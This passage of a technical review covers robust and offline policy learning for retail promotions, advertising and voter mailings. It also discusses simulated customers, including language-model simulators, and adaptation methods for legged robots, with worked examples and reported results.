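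The two coupons from the earlier example show a problem with this rule. Coupon A earns $10 half the time, and coupon B always earns $4. With a budget of $0.50, the rule gives δ = 0.005, the radius at which A's worst-case value falls to $4.50. The retailer still sends A at that radius, so it gives up no expected earnings and gains no protection. With a budget of $1, the rule allows any radius, because B's worst-case value is $4 at every δ.

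The rule goes wrong because the difference in value combines two kinds of loss, the harm that the adversary does and the reward the firm gives up at home. Plotting the home value of each robust policy against δ would be more informative. For the coupons, that value stays at $5 until δ reaches about 0.02 and then drops to $4. Neither measure shows how different the new market is likely to be.

The other way is to measure how existing markets differ from each other. The KL divergence between two markets splits into two parts:

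total divergence = divergence in the mix of customers + average divergence in their responses

A firm with records from several markets can estimate both parts. The result is useful only if the new market differs from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other. A chain with shops in ten American states could calculate a precise δ for an eleventh state, but that δ might be much too small for France.

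### Letters to Michigan voters

The method's main test on real data concerns election mailings, not sales. Blanchet and colleagues used records of 180,002 voters, each from a different household, from an experiment before Michigan's primary election of August 2006. Ten characteristics describe each voter, including year of birth, sex, household size and whether the person had voted in earlier elections. The experimenters assigned one of five actions at random:

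| Action | Probability | Cost, in votes |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 10/18 | 0.30 |
| A letter urging people to do their civic duty | 2/18 | 0.32 |
| A letter saying that researchers would check who voted | 2/18 | 0.34 |
| A letter showing the household's own voting record | 2/18 | 0.36 |
| A letter that also showed the neighbours' records | 2/18 | 0.38 |

The last letter put the most social pressure on people, so it would probably score highest if only turnout counted. Blanchet and colleagues subtracted a cost from each result, so a person who received the last letter and voted scored 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. They set the costs close to the average turnout under each action, so treating everyone the same way would score roughly zero on average across the whole dataset.

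To imitate a move to a new city, the researchers trained policies on 100 of the 101 cities and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every city. Age profiles differ between cities, which is covariate shift. Unrecorded factors such as occupation probably differ too, and could change how people respond to a letter. The researchers compared an ordinary decision tree with robust trees trained at four radii. All the trees were small, dividing voters into at most four groups.

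The table shows the spread of the 101 city scores and the scores near the bottom, both in net votes per 100 voters. About five of the cities score below the 5th percentile.

| Policy | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 9.9 | −11.0 | −6.9 | −3.6 |
| Robust, δ = 0.1 | 9.9 | −10.1 | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Robust, δ = 0.2 | 9.0 | −7.9 | −5.2 | −2.2 |
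| Robust, δ = 0.3 | 8.6 | −6.8 | −4.1 | −1.9 |
| Robust, δ = 0.4 | 8.6 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −2.0 |

The robust trees did better in the bad cities, and most of the improvement had appeared by δ = 0.3. The ordinary tree averaged 3.9 net votes per 100 voters. Blanchet and colleagues describe the robust trees' averages as comparable, and slightly better at a suitable radius such as 0.1.

Some of the improvement may come from how the test scores a policy. To score a tree that sends the neighbours letter, the test can use only the one voter in nine who received that letter, each counted nine times. For a tree that sends nothing, it can use more than half of the voters. At the turnout rates implied by the costs, random error in a city's score is about 2.4 times as large for the neighbours letter as for no letter. A policy that sends fewer letters would therefore show a narrower spread and fewer very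 bad scores even if its true results were no steadier.

The robust trees seem to send fewer letters as the radius grows. In Blanchet and colleagues' example with δ = 0.4, the tree sends nothing to almost everyone, because the reward for doing nothing varies least. A retailer that followed the same logic would enter the new country with hardly any promotions. That may be a sensible way to avoid losses, but it doesn't help much in deciding whom to target.

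They also used these data to estimate a radius. They randomly split the training cities into groups of 20% and 80%, estimated the divergence between the groups, and repeated this 100 times. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. This procedure probably underestimates the shift to a single city, because an unusual city can differ from the rest much more than a pool of twenty, in which many of the differences between cities average out.

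### Letting only the responses change

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that guarding against every joint change in customers and their responses is too cautious. A firm can often find out who its new customers are and correct for a change in the mix. It needs to assume the worst case only for how those customers will respond, which it can't observe.

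The shoppers from the first section show how overcautious a joint set can be. Regulars make up 80% of shoppers at home but only 30% in the new market. The divergence between these two mixes is about 0.58, so a joint set needs at least that radius to include the new market. But that radius also lets the adversary leave the mix unchanged and change the responses instead, cutting coupon A's chance of earning $10 from 50% to about 2%. A retailer that already knows the new mix gains nothing by preparing for such a drop.

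Wang and colleagues keep the mix fixed and give the responses of each kind of customer x their own KL set of radius δ:

worst-case value = average over customers x of { lowest expected reward from x within the KL set }

Every environment in this set also belongs to the joint set of the same radius, so the adversary is weaker and a given policy's worst-case value is at least as high as it is over the joint set.

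The dual now has to be solved separately for each kind of customer, because the best α depends on x. The estimator fits three models, each on records it doesn't use for the final average. One predicts how likely the old policy was to make each offer, another gives the unknowns in the dual for each customer, and the third predicts the resulting dual term. The final step combines prediction with reweighting:

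estimate for a customer = prediction + weight × (actual result − prediction)

The weight is zero if the old and new policies made different offers. Suppose the new policy gives every customer a coupon, while the old one gave coupons to one in five at random. A model predicts that a customer with a coupon will spend $5, but such customers really spend $6. Customers who received a coupon have a weight of 5, so their estimate is 5 + 5 × (6 − 5) = $10. The estimate for the rest is $5, and the average is the correct $6. If the prediction is right but the weights are wrong, the corrections average to zero and the estimate is still right.

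Statisticians call such an estimator "doubly robust" because it can remain accurate despite an error in either part. This is different from being robust to a new market. Here, it means that both models can learn fairly slowly from the data without spoiling the final estimate. The regret again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and Wang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a faster rate. They solve the dual once for each offer, which avoids fitting new models for every possible policy.

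They compared their method with an adapted version of Blanchet and colleagues' algorithm on simulated customers whose mix didn't change. With 19,500 records, the worst-case values were:

| Radius | Only responses change | Joint change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

The new method's values are about three to four times as high, but the method was designed to maximise this measure. Wang and colleagues also created 100 test sets with randomly altered responses at a radius of 0.1, and recorded each policy's lowest average reward. The new method scored 0.217 and the older one 0.202, a gain of about 7%. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to what a firm might see, since a real market is unlikely to change in the most harmful way for every kind of customer at once.

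Their test on real data used a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people. The policy decided whether a public or private agency should counsel each person, and the reward was a new job within six months. The new method again had higher worst-case values. However, the researchers only calculated the effect of perturbations and did not train the policy in one part of France and test it in another.

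### Correcting for a known change in the mix

If a firm knows the new mix, it can reweight its old records a second time:

extra weight = share of this kind of customer in the new market / share at home

When regulars fall from 80% of shoppers to 30%, each regular's record gets a weight of 0.375 and each occasional shopper's record gets a weight of 3.5. The policy that sends coupons only to occasional shoppers then has an estimated value of $6.50, which is its true value in the new market if each group responds as before. However, 10,000 weighted records are only about as informative as 3,900 records drawn directly from the new mix of shoppers.

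Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) credit a weighting method of this kind to Uehara and co-authors, and warn that extreme weights make its estimates very noisy (*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*). If a type of customer is a hundred times as common abroad as at home, it would get a weight of 100, and a few lucky sales to such customers could then dominate the estimate.

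Guo and colleagues instead build caution into the prediction of rewards. Their model relies on the log for customers who are common in it, and moves towards a default guess for customers who are rare in the home market but common in the new one. The firm has to choose the default, which matters most when the shift is large. In tests on benchmark datasets, the method beat the alternatives in 72% of the cases where both the policy and the mix of customers changed. It evaluates a given policy but doesn't search for a good one, and it assumes that similar customers respond the same way in both markets.

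That assumption is often wrong. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from 65 sites, in which different laboratories had repeated the same social science experiments. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, correcting for differences in recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. Their prediction intervals missed the actual results too often. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which the mix of participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

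A firm should therefore allow for changes in how customers respond, even after it has corrected for the different mix of customers. Wang and colleagues say their method can be extended to do both. The firm would reweight its records to match the new customers, then assume the worst case only for how those customers respond.

Jin and colleagues' results also suggest how large that allowance should be. On a standardised scale, the hidden change in responses was often smaller than the visible change in the mix. Intervals built on this pattern contained the actual results about as often as intended. Worst-case intervals did too but were much wider, even though the researchers had set the size of the worst case using results that nobody would have in practice.

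A retailer therefore probably needs a larger δ for a country whose customers look very different than for one whose customers look familiar. The retailer can't get the value of δ from this pattern, because the standardised scale isn't the KL divergence. The pattern also comes from laboratories trying to run identical experiments, so their differences were mostly small and accidental. Jin and colleagues warn that it may fail when researchers recruit participants differently, for example by switching from students to middle-aged people. Entering a new country may be closer to that case, since the shops, the competitors and the advertising all change too.

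### Evidence from hotels and promotions

Xu and colleagues tested their pricing method on hotel searches from the travel site Expedia. They trained the policies on 500 records of hotels with one to three stars and planned to test them on four- and five-star hotels, which would have been a real change of market. However, the stress test, as they describe it, used records from the training data, resampled to be less favourable. They then estimated the revenue with a regression fitted to the training data.

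Their method scored 6.35, the earlier robust method 6.25 and the ordinary policy 6.20. The standard errors were between 0.6 and 0.9, several times larger than the differences between the scores. These results don't show that either robust method sets better prices than the ordinary policy, even in the resampled data.

The promotion study by Simester and colleagues is closer to a real launch because it used two large field experiments with prospective customers. The first provided training data for seven common targeting methods. The second tested the seven resulting policies alongside uniform policies that treated everyone the same way. Model-driven targeting lost its advantage under covariate and concept shift.

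The experiments don't test whether worst-case training would have preserved the advantage of model-driven targeting. They do suggest that a retailer entering a new country could cheaply check its imported policy by giving a random share of customers the same offer. If the targeted customers don't bring in more than this group, the policy isn't worth using.

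## Repeated promotions, budgets and simulated customers

A coupon can affect more than the current sale. It may bring a customer back often enough to form a habit, or teach them to wait for the next discount. It also uses up money that the retailer could have spent on someone else. A contextual bandit leaves out these effects because it models each offer as affecting only the current sale. A retailer that sends offers every week therefore faces a Markov decision process, in which each offer affects both current profit and the next state.

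### Habits and waiting

*Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at Lyft, a ride-hailing company. The state is one of eight rider types, based on how recently and how often a person rode in the past 28 days and how much they spent. The action is whether to send a discount that week, and the reward is the rider's business value that week. "Promising" riders have ridden recently and spend a lot, but ride rarely. A discount more than doubled their estimated chance of becoming "champions", who score high on all three measures.

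Planning ahead therefore changes who gets a coupon. A policy that maximised only the current week's reward favoured dormant riders, whose immediate response was strongest, while the long-term policy favoured new riders, who might form a habit. Ramachandiran and colleagues estimate that the long-term policy is worth 8% more than the short-sighted one and 19% more than Lyft's past policy. They trained it on 52 weeks of data and calculated these gains from a model of the next 16 weeks, without sending any rider an offer from the new policy.

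They don't report how many riders learned to wait for discounts, but an invented example shows why that matters. A shopper who pays full price brings in $10 a week without a coupon and $12 with one. Each coupon has a 30% chance of turning this shopper into one who buys only with coupons, brings in $6 a week and never changes back. A one-step policy sends the coupon because it brings in $2 more that week. But with a discount factor of 0.9 per week, sending a coupon every week is worth about $76, while sending none is worth $100.

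If the chance were 2%, weekly coupons would be worth about $111, and the retailer should send them. The two policies are equally good when the chance is about 5.6%. A move from a market with a 2% chance to one with a 30% chance is a dynamics shift that a one-step model can't represent. Guarding against it may take only a small uncertainty set. Around a nominal chance of 2%, a KL set with a radius of about 0.022 reaches 5.6%, and at any larger radius the robust policy stops sending coupons to full-price shoppers.

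### BCORLE(λ): putting a price on the budget

Taobao Deals, a shopping app owned by Alibaba, gives users a coupon when they first open it each day. Zhang, Tang and colleagues, in *BCORLE(λ)*, present a system that chooses the coupon's value:

- The state contains the user's age, gender, location and similar details, along with a record of past logins.
- The action is one of 13 coupon values, from 0.50 to 1.10 yuan.
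- The reward is 0 if the user opens the app the next day and −1 otherwise.
- The budget is 4.1 yuan per user over seven days.

The system handles the budget by putting a price, λ, on every yuan it gives away:

adjusted reward = reward − λ · coupon value

Suppose a user returns the next day with probability 0.70 after a 0.50-yuan coupon and 0.85 after a 1.10-yuan coupon, and we ignore later days. At λ = 0.1, the smaller coupon scores −0.35 and the larger scores −0.26, so the larger is better. At λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.55 and −0.70, so the smaller is better.

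Earlier methods picked a λ, trained a policy, checked its spending, and repeated these steps until the spending fitted the budget. Zhang and colleagues train only once. They copy each logged record many times with different values of λ, recalculate the reward, and give λ to the neural network as an extra input. They estimate what the policy would spend at each λ and choose one that keeps spending just under the budget. If the budget changes, they choose another λ without retraining. In a simulation with 10,000 users, this shortened training from 2.2 hours to 0.4 hours.

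Another network imitates the old policy, and for each kind of user, the system rules out any coupon that the old policy was very unlikely to send. This keeps the new policy from favouring coupons that look good only because the log has few examples of them.

Zhang and colleagues trained the system on the check-ins of over two million users from January to March 2021, then ran a live test from 9 to 22 March. The app already used the first two methods in the table, which predict whether each user will return the next day and divide the budget accordingly. BCQ and REM are the two offline reinforcement-learning methods that BCORLE(λ) combines.

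| Method | Logins per user, week 1 | Logins per user, week 2 | Gain in logins per yuan over logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.04 | 5.31 | – |
| Boosted decision trees | 5.04 | 5.38 | −0.3%, then 1.1% |
| BCQ | 5.68 | 5.88 | 12.4%, then 10.7% |
| REM | 5.71 | 5.91 | 13.2%, then 11.2% |
| BCORLE(λ) | 5.83 | 5.99 | 15.5%, then 13.2% |

Every method spent between 4.05 and 4.08 yuan per user. Most of the gain came with the switch to offline reinforcement learning, and BCORLE(λ)'s gain was about two percentage points larger than REM's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to planning beyond the next day, but the reinforcement-learning methods also used different models from the other two methods.

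BCORLE(λ) is designed to handle one kind of change, a new budget, and its live test used only one budget. It has no uncertainty set for changes in customer behavior. The live test ran in the same app as the training, with almost no delay between them, so it gives little evidence about how the policy would work for shoppers who respond differently. The choice of λ also assumes that customers behave as they did in the training data. The system's estimate of spending was off by only 0.02 yuan in Taobao Deals, but the same λ could exceed the budget in a country where people open the app more often. The reward counts visits, not purchases or profit.

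### RetailSynth: coupons for simulated shoppers

A retailer without millions of logged check-ins could train on simulated customers instead. *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions* (Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) compares coupon policies using a simulator called RetailSynth. Each simulated shopper decides, in order, whether to visit the shop, which categories to buy from, which product to take and how many. The policy receives a summary of past purchases and chooses a discount on everything in the shop. Its reward is revenue.

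The researchers gave 100,000 simulated shoppers random coupons for 50 time steps, or about a year, and trained several algorithms on the results. They then let each trained policy choose the coupons for 20 more steps. The table compares the policies with random coupons, which score 1 on each measure.

| Policy | Revenue | Customers retained | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupons | 1.12 | 0.90 | None |
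| Linear bandits (two versions) | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Neural-network bandit | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.71 |

DQN kept the most customers, but its discounts were so generous that it earned less than random coupons. The linear bandits optimize only immediate revenue, yet they earned as much as PPO, which also accounts for future revenue. They also needed less data. With a tenth of the training customers, their revenue fell by about 1%, compared with 7% for PPO.

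Planning may have mattered little because shoppers in RetailSynth can't learn to wait for coupons. Each shopper's sensitivity to price stays fixed, and a discount makes the next visit more likely. Xia and colleagues also changed the simulator after originally fitting it to grocery data, raising the chance of a visit from about 50% to 90% and cutting the number of products from 26,176 to 2,514.

The simulated customers follow the same rules in training and testing, so the benchmark doesn't test shifts in how customers respond. Xia and colleagues say that moving a policy from simulation to real shops requires a more accurate customer model.

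### Why simulated customers mislead

In marketing, the counterpart of the sim-to-real gap is the error in a simulator's predictions of how customers will respond. A retailer can't measure shoppers' reactions to a new offer in advance, as a roboticist can weigh a robot and time its motors, so it has to fit a simulator to its logs. If the retailer mostly sent coupons to customers who were about to leave, the simulator may wrongly predict that coupons drive people away. *SACO* (2025) points to another difficulty, which is that earlier coupons affect how people respond to later ones.

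Small errors also build up over repeated offers, as they do over a robot's steps. Training makes this worse because it favors actions with the highest simulated reward, including those whose reward the simulator overestimates. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns about both problems. According to *Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, transfer from simulated to real users "easily fails".

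Even simulators built from the same records can score the same policy differently. *EVOL* (2026) tests policies that recommend a sequence of lessons to students. The researchers kept the policies fixed but retrained the simulated student four times, with different random seeds and subsets of the data. Scores fell across the methods. Real students could differ from all of these simulators in ways the records don't show.

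### Many simulators or a worst case

*Sim2Rec* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) responds to this problem by training a policy in a set of simulators instead of one, and tests the approach at the ride-hailing company DiDi. A policy trained in all of the simulators can't succeed by exploiting an error in just one, though it can still exploit an error they share. A separate network infers from users' behaviour which simulated pattern they resemble, and the policy uses this to choose its recommendations. Sim2Rec optimises average performance across its simulators, so it isn't worst-case training.

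Worst-case training does appear in *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Meta decides whether to show many or few ads in a session. More ads bring in more money now, but in Meta's data, people then read fewer posts and take longer to return. The state therefore includes earlier ad decisions, and the reward combines revenue and engagement.

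Liu and colleagues don't need a customer simulator. They put an uncertainty set around the transitions in the log and choose its shape so that the adversary's minimum becomes a penalty:

worst-case next value = estimated next value − δ · ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the size of the value network's weights, excluding a constant term. Large weights let the value differ sharply between states, so an adversary can do more harm by moving people into bad states. The penalty barely increases training time.

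Both networks were trained on one day's data from before noon and tested on data from the afternoon, when people behaved differently in similar situations. The test measured how well each network picked sessions where extra advertisements would earn the most with the least loss of engagement. The robust network scored 0.729 and the ordinary one 0.696, a gain of about 5%. On the morning data, the robust network scored only about 1% lower. One day's data isn't enough to tell how large the gain would be after a longer or less familiar shift.

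The live system used a simpler decision tree that Meta trained to copy the robust network, because running either network for so many users would have been slow and expensive. The tree scored 0.705 on the afternoon data, only slightly above the ordinary network.

In a three-week live test, Meta used the tree to choose sessions in which to show fewer advertisements. Time spent rose by 0.1% and advertising value fell by 0.002%. Choosing sessions at random raised time spent by 0.08% and lowered advertising value by 0.25%. Liu and colleagues divide the gain in time spent by the loss in advertising value, which gives an efficiency of 50 for the tree and 0.32 for random choice. However, the loss used to calculate the 50 isn't statistically different from zero. The test shows that the system chose sessions better than chance, but it doesn't show that robust training helped.

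### Language models as simulated customers

Some recent simulators use a language model to play the customer. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a serious error in two of them. They changed the instructions for low-activity simulated users to make them highly active, but kept their tastes the same. In one simulator, this raised average satisfaction with film recommendations from 3.18 to 7.44.

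The active simulated users gave a score of 6.51 to recommendations even when nine out of ten were poor matches. That was about twice the score the less active users gave a list with far more good matches. In contrast, more active real users of the film site tended to give lower ratings. A policy trained on such simulated users could earn a high reward for bad recommendations. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by making each simulated user compare a page with a standard based on that person's real history before deciding whether to continue.

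*SimRec* (2026) trains a recommendation policy by reinforcement learning on simulated users. It addresses a different error, in which a simulated user that is given the target product reveals it in conversation. SimRec's user is given only its current need, and responds to each suggestion by saying what the product lacks.

Simulated customers can still help in choosing between a few options. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model customers daily schedules, locations and budgets, and used them to predict the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. The predictions matched the real results more closely than earlier simulators' did. The researchers also used simulated customers to choose settings for a live recommender. Real users then viewed 4.15 pages on average, compared with 3.21 before the change and 3.26 with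 settings chosen by a standard accuracy measure.

This is a less demanding use than training a policy, which searches much harder for weaknesses in the simulator.

### Offers that never reach the customer

A policy can also fail because the website doesn't carry out its decisions. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Learning for Runtime Uncertainty* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples. Heavy traffic may force a site to switch to a backup that shows everyone the same products, an item may run out of stock, or a data pipeline may break. Customers then don't see what the policy chose, even though their tastes haven't changed.

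Xu and colleagues prepare for this with a one-step robust method. It assumes an adversary can multiply or divide the old policy's probability of making each recommendation by up to e^α, and it chooses the new policy with the highest estimated reward in the worst case. At α = 0.2, a recommendation with a planned probability of 50% could actually be made with a probability between about 41% and 59%. No finite α can reduce a probability to zero, so the method doesn't cover a product that has sold out. A retailer can handle that case more simply by checking its stock before it shows the product.

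A 21-day live test of product recommendations on a large American shopping site compared this method with ordinary offline learning. The robust policy consistently did better, though the main paper doesn't give the size of the gain. Both policies used the same training data and type of model, so the comparison tests the robust objective itself.

### What the live tests compare

| System | Decision | Training objective | Live comparison |
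|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Daily coupons | Average reward within a budget | Methods that predict only the next day |
| Liu and colleagues | Advertisements in successive sessions | Worst case | Random choice of sessions |
| Xu and colleagues | Single recommendations | Worst case | The same approach without robustness |

Only the one-step method of Xu and colleagues has evidence from live tests that worst-case training beats ordinary training, and that method protects against serving failures, not changes in customers. For repeated decisions, the closest evidence is the 5% gain on Meta's afternoon data. The live tests provide much stronger evidence for using reinforcement learning for repeated offers than for making that learning robust.

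Approaches not framed as reinforcement learning have also done well in live tests. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) alters a recommender's training data to imitate changes over time. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026) reports a statistically significant gain over a production system in a four-week test. It uses a generative model instead of reinforcement learning, partly on the grounds that offline reinforcement learning is too conservative.

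None of these live tests moved a policy to a new country. The Michigan voter study tested robust policies on cities left out of their training, but it used past data and a single decision per person. None of these studies tested whether worst-case training helps a retailer planning repeated promotions in a new market.

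## Adapting, monitoring and falling back after deployment

Running a policy in a new setting immediately provides evidence about that setting. A fixed robust policy doesn't learn from that evidence, so its guarantee covers only the environments its designers put in the uncertainty set.

Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that a shift beyond the chosen radius can push earnings below the guaranteed level. The ordinary policy can still earn more than the robust one after such a shift, although they say it would do much worse. In the earlier example, where tills reject coupon B one time in five, the robust policy sends B and earns $3.20, while the ordinary policy still earns $5 if the tills accept coupon A.

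Robots have the same problem. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. A policy trained with payloads of up to 3 kg failed every trial with 15 kg. Widening the training range to 20 kg didn't help. In simulation, the robot then walked on its knees, which kept it stable, but the researchers wanted upright walking and counted every attempt as a failure.

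### When the reward stops measuring the goal

The reward probably explains the kneeling. Following the commanded speed exactly earns 1.5 points, while each non-foot body part touching the ground subtracts only 0.25. Kneeling therefore increases the total reward if it prevents enough falls.

A reward that works well at home can also fail abroad. Suppose a retailer rewards its policy for clicks. At home, each shopper who clicks eventually brings in $20, and a discount costs $4 per click. Abroad, shoppers who click on a discount bring in $3 and never return, while those who click without one are as loyal as shoppers at home.

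| | Click rate in both markets | Profit per shopper at home | Profit per shopper abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 30% | $4.80 | −$0.30 |
| No discount | 10% | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Worst-case training doesn't correct this, because it maximises clicks in the least favourable environment without accounting for loyalty. With a KL set of radius 0.05, the worst-case click rates are about 16% with the discount and 2% without, so the robust policy sends the discount. A larger radius lowers both rates but never makes "no discount" the better choice. Putting the uncertainty set around the reward accounts for a drop in the number of clicks, but not in the value of each click.

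Learning from local data doesn't help either. Shoppers abroad do click on discounts, so a policy that learns from their clicks will keep sending discounts.

People have to notice the problem and change the reward. Gazi and colleagues describe deployment as a cycle in which a system learns online, people analyse its data, and a revised system replaces it. The retailer could reward full-price purchases made three months later, but it would have to wait three months for each result. Shorter tests can miss the problem. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) reports revenue and profit from 11 days of a live coupon test. Profit is a better measure than clicks, but 11 days is too short to show whether customers became loyal. If the designer can state the missing goal as a limit, training can include it as a cost, as SPiDR does for a robot arm's joints.

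### Rapid motor adaptation

When the dynamics change, a robot can learn about the change by moving. The same command to a joint produces a different movement if the robot is carrying a load or standing on oil. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this difference to control a four-legged robot without a camera. Their method, rapid motor adaptation (RMA), has four steps:

1. In simulation, an encoder network receives 17 numbers that the real robot can't measure directly, such as friction, payload and the strength of each motor. It compresses them into eight numbers, z.
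2. A base policy receives z, the robot's sensor readings and its previous action, and chooses target joint positions. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together.
3. Another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last half second of readings and actions. Its training minimises the squared error ‖estimated z − z‖².
4. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the base policy acts 100 times a second.

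While the module trains, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates. These are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles as well as smooth walking.

RMA adapts only its estimate of the robot's situation. Its networks don't change after training, so it is strictly speaking a fixed policy with a short memory.

Kumar and colleagues tested RMA in simulation under conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, which changed about once a second.

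| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy given the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Fixed policy with domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical numbers directly | 56.5% |
| RMA's base policy without the module | 52.1% |

The 11-point lead over domain randomisation is the best measure of what adaptation adds. The base policy without the module is a weaker comparison because it lacks an input it was trained to use. Estimating the physical properties directly may do worse because different combinations of them can produce the same motion, and the policy needs only enough information to adjust its gait.

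The physical robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and descended steps on a hiking trail in 70%. It also carried up to 12 kg, roughly its own weight, with a high success rate. With the module switched off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but didn't move forward. The researchers left the randomised policy out of the physical tests to avoid damaging the robot, so the evidence that RMA beats that policy comes only from simulation.

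### Successors to RMA

Researchers soon extended the method to other machines. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses two seconds of history, and *DexFormer* (2026) lists versions for robot arms and hands.

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimate a four-legged robot's body mass and the range of each joint. After a sudden change, the estimates settle within 0.4 seconds. They compared this method with the same policy run as if the body were normal, in ten trials per condition on a physical robot.

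| Change to the robot | Assuming a normal body | With estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One front leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| One front leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg payload | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg payload | 0% | 50% |

The paper's abstract describes stable walking with a fully locked leg, but the robot failed seven of the ten trials at the tightest limit. The comparison also favours adaptation, because the other policy acts on wrong information about the robot's body.

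Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, gave a policy up to 18 seconds of memory, which it keeps after a fall. They trained it on about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies. It then controlled ten simulated robots it had not trained on, and scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, compared with 0.99 for policies trained for each robot.

When the researchers locked one knee of a physical four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then learned within two or three seconds to walk on the other three legs. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. Training took 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot. The physical tests are demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how reliable this recovery is.

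Dai and colleagues change the policy itself. They run 20 versions of it on the robot for about 30 minutes in total and use the data to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's movements. They then train the policy inside this model. Several copies of the model's final layers make separate predictions, and the policy loses reward where they disagree, much as SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators.

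This is how often each method succeeded in simulation:

| Method | 15 kg payload | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with wide randomisation | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator refitted to the new data | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model and further training | 97% | 99% |

The refitted simulator failed on the slippery floor because it estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. RMA needed no data collected beforehand and did almost as well there as the full method, so the half hour of data helped mainly with the heavy load. RMA's 70% is uncertain because its results varied widely between three training runs.

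On the physical robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil. The original policy, trained with narrow randomisation, failed every time.

### Learning from local customers

Blanchet and colleagues leave combining a robust first policy with online learning to future work. A simple version would start with coupon B and send coupon A to a random tenth of customers. After 1,000 customers, 100 have received A, which is enough to estimate its average earnings to within about $1. If A earns only its worst-case $2.80, the trial costs 100 × $1.20 = $120. If A earns $5, switching to it earns $1 more from every later customer.

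Data from the old market can shorten such trials, if the retailer can tell when to stop trusting them. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, give each offer an optimistic score:

score = min{ highest plausible value from local data, highest plausible value from old and local data, with an allowance for shift }

Suppose an offer earned $5 at home and the retailer allows for a shift of $1, so the old data limit its value to about $6. After four local customers, the limit from local data might be $6.50. The score is the lower of the two limits, $6. After 100 customers, the local limit might be $4.60, which becomes the score, and the old data no longer affect it. The algorithm favours offers with high scores, so it keeps testing an offer until the evidence shows that another is better.

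The allowance can differ between customer characteristics. For example, the effect of income on spending may carry over to the new market better than the effect of age. Han and colleagues' algorithm can also estimate the allowance from the gap between old and local results. If the gap persists, the allowance grows and the algorithm goes back to using only local data.

In theory, the method's worst-case losses grow no faster than those of a standard algorithm that starts from scratch. The version with an estimated allowance is guaranteed to improve on starting from scratch only if the old data are useful, so it doesn't contradict the argument in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling* that a learner must know a limit on the shift in advance. Han and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. A cautious retailer may still want to begin with a robust policy, which starts with offers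 that are unlikely to be bad, because this method starts by trying offers that might be good.

Online learning has worked in live marketing. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) reports gains from a three-week randomised experiment with 6.4 million users of an app that operates in several markets. The experiment measured the value of personalised messages but did not test moving a policy from one market to another.

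### Speed, risk and data

| Approach | Time to respond | Data needed from the new setting | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed robust policy | None | None | A shift outside the uncertainty set |
| RMA | Under a second | Half a second of motion | A wrong estimate, or a change unlike any in training |
| LocoFormer | Seconds, sometimes several attempts | Recent motion, including falls | Damage from falling |
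| Retraining in a learned model | 30 minutes of data collection, plus training | About 30 minutes of motion | Falls during collection, errors in the model |
| Online learning from customers | Days to months | Often hundreds of responses per offer | Poor offers that drive customers away |

A walking robot gets feedback on each action almost at once, and one that can get up after a fall can try again. A retailer waits much longer and may never win back a lost customer, so its first policy matters more. Even RMA needs varied training, because its adaptation module can only recognise conditions similar to those in its simulator.

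### Testing a policy on old logs

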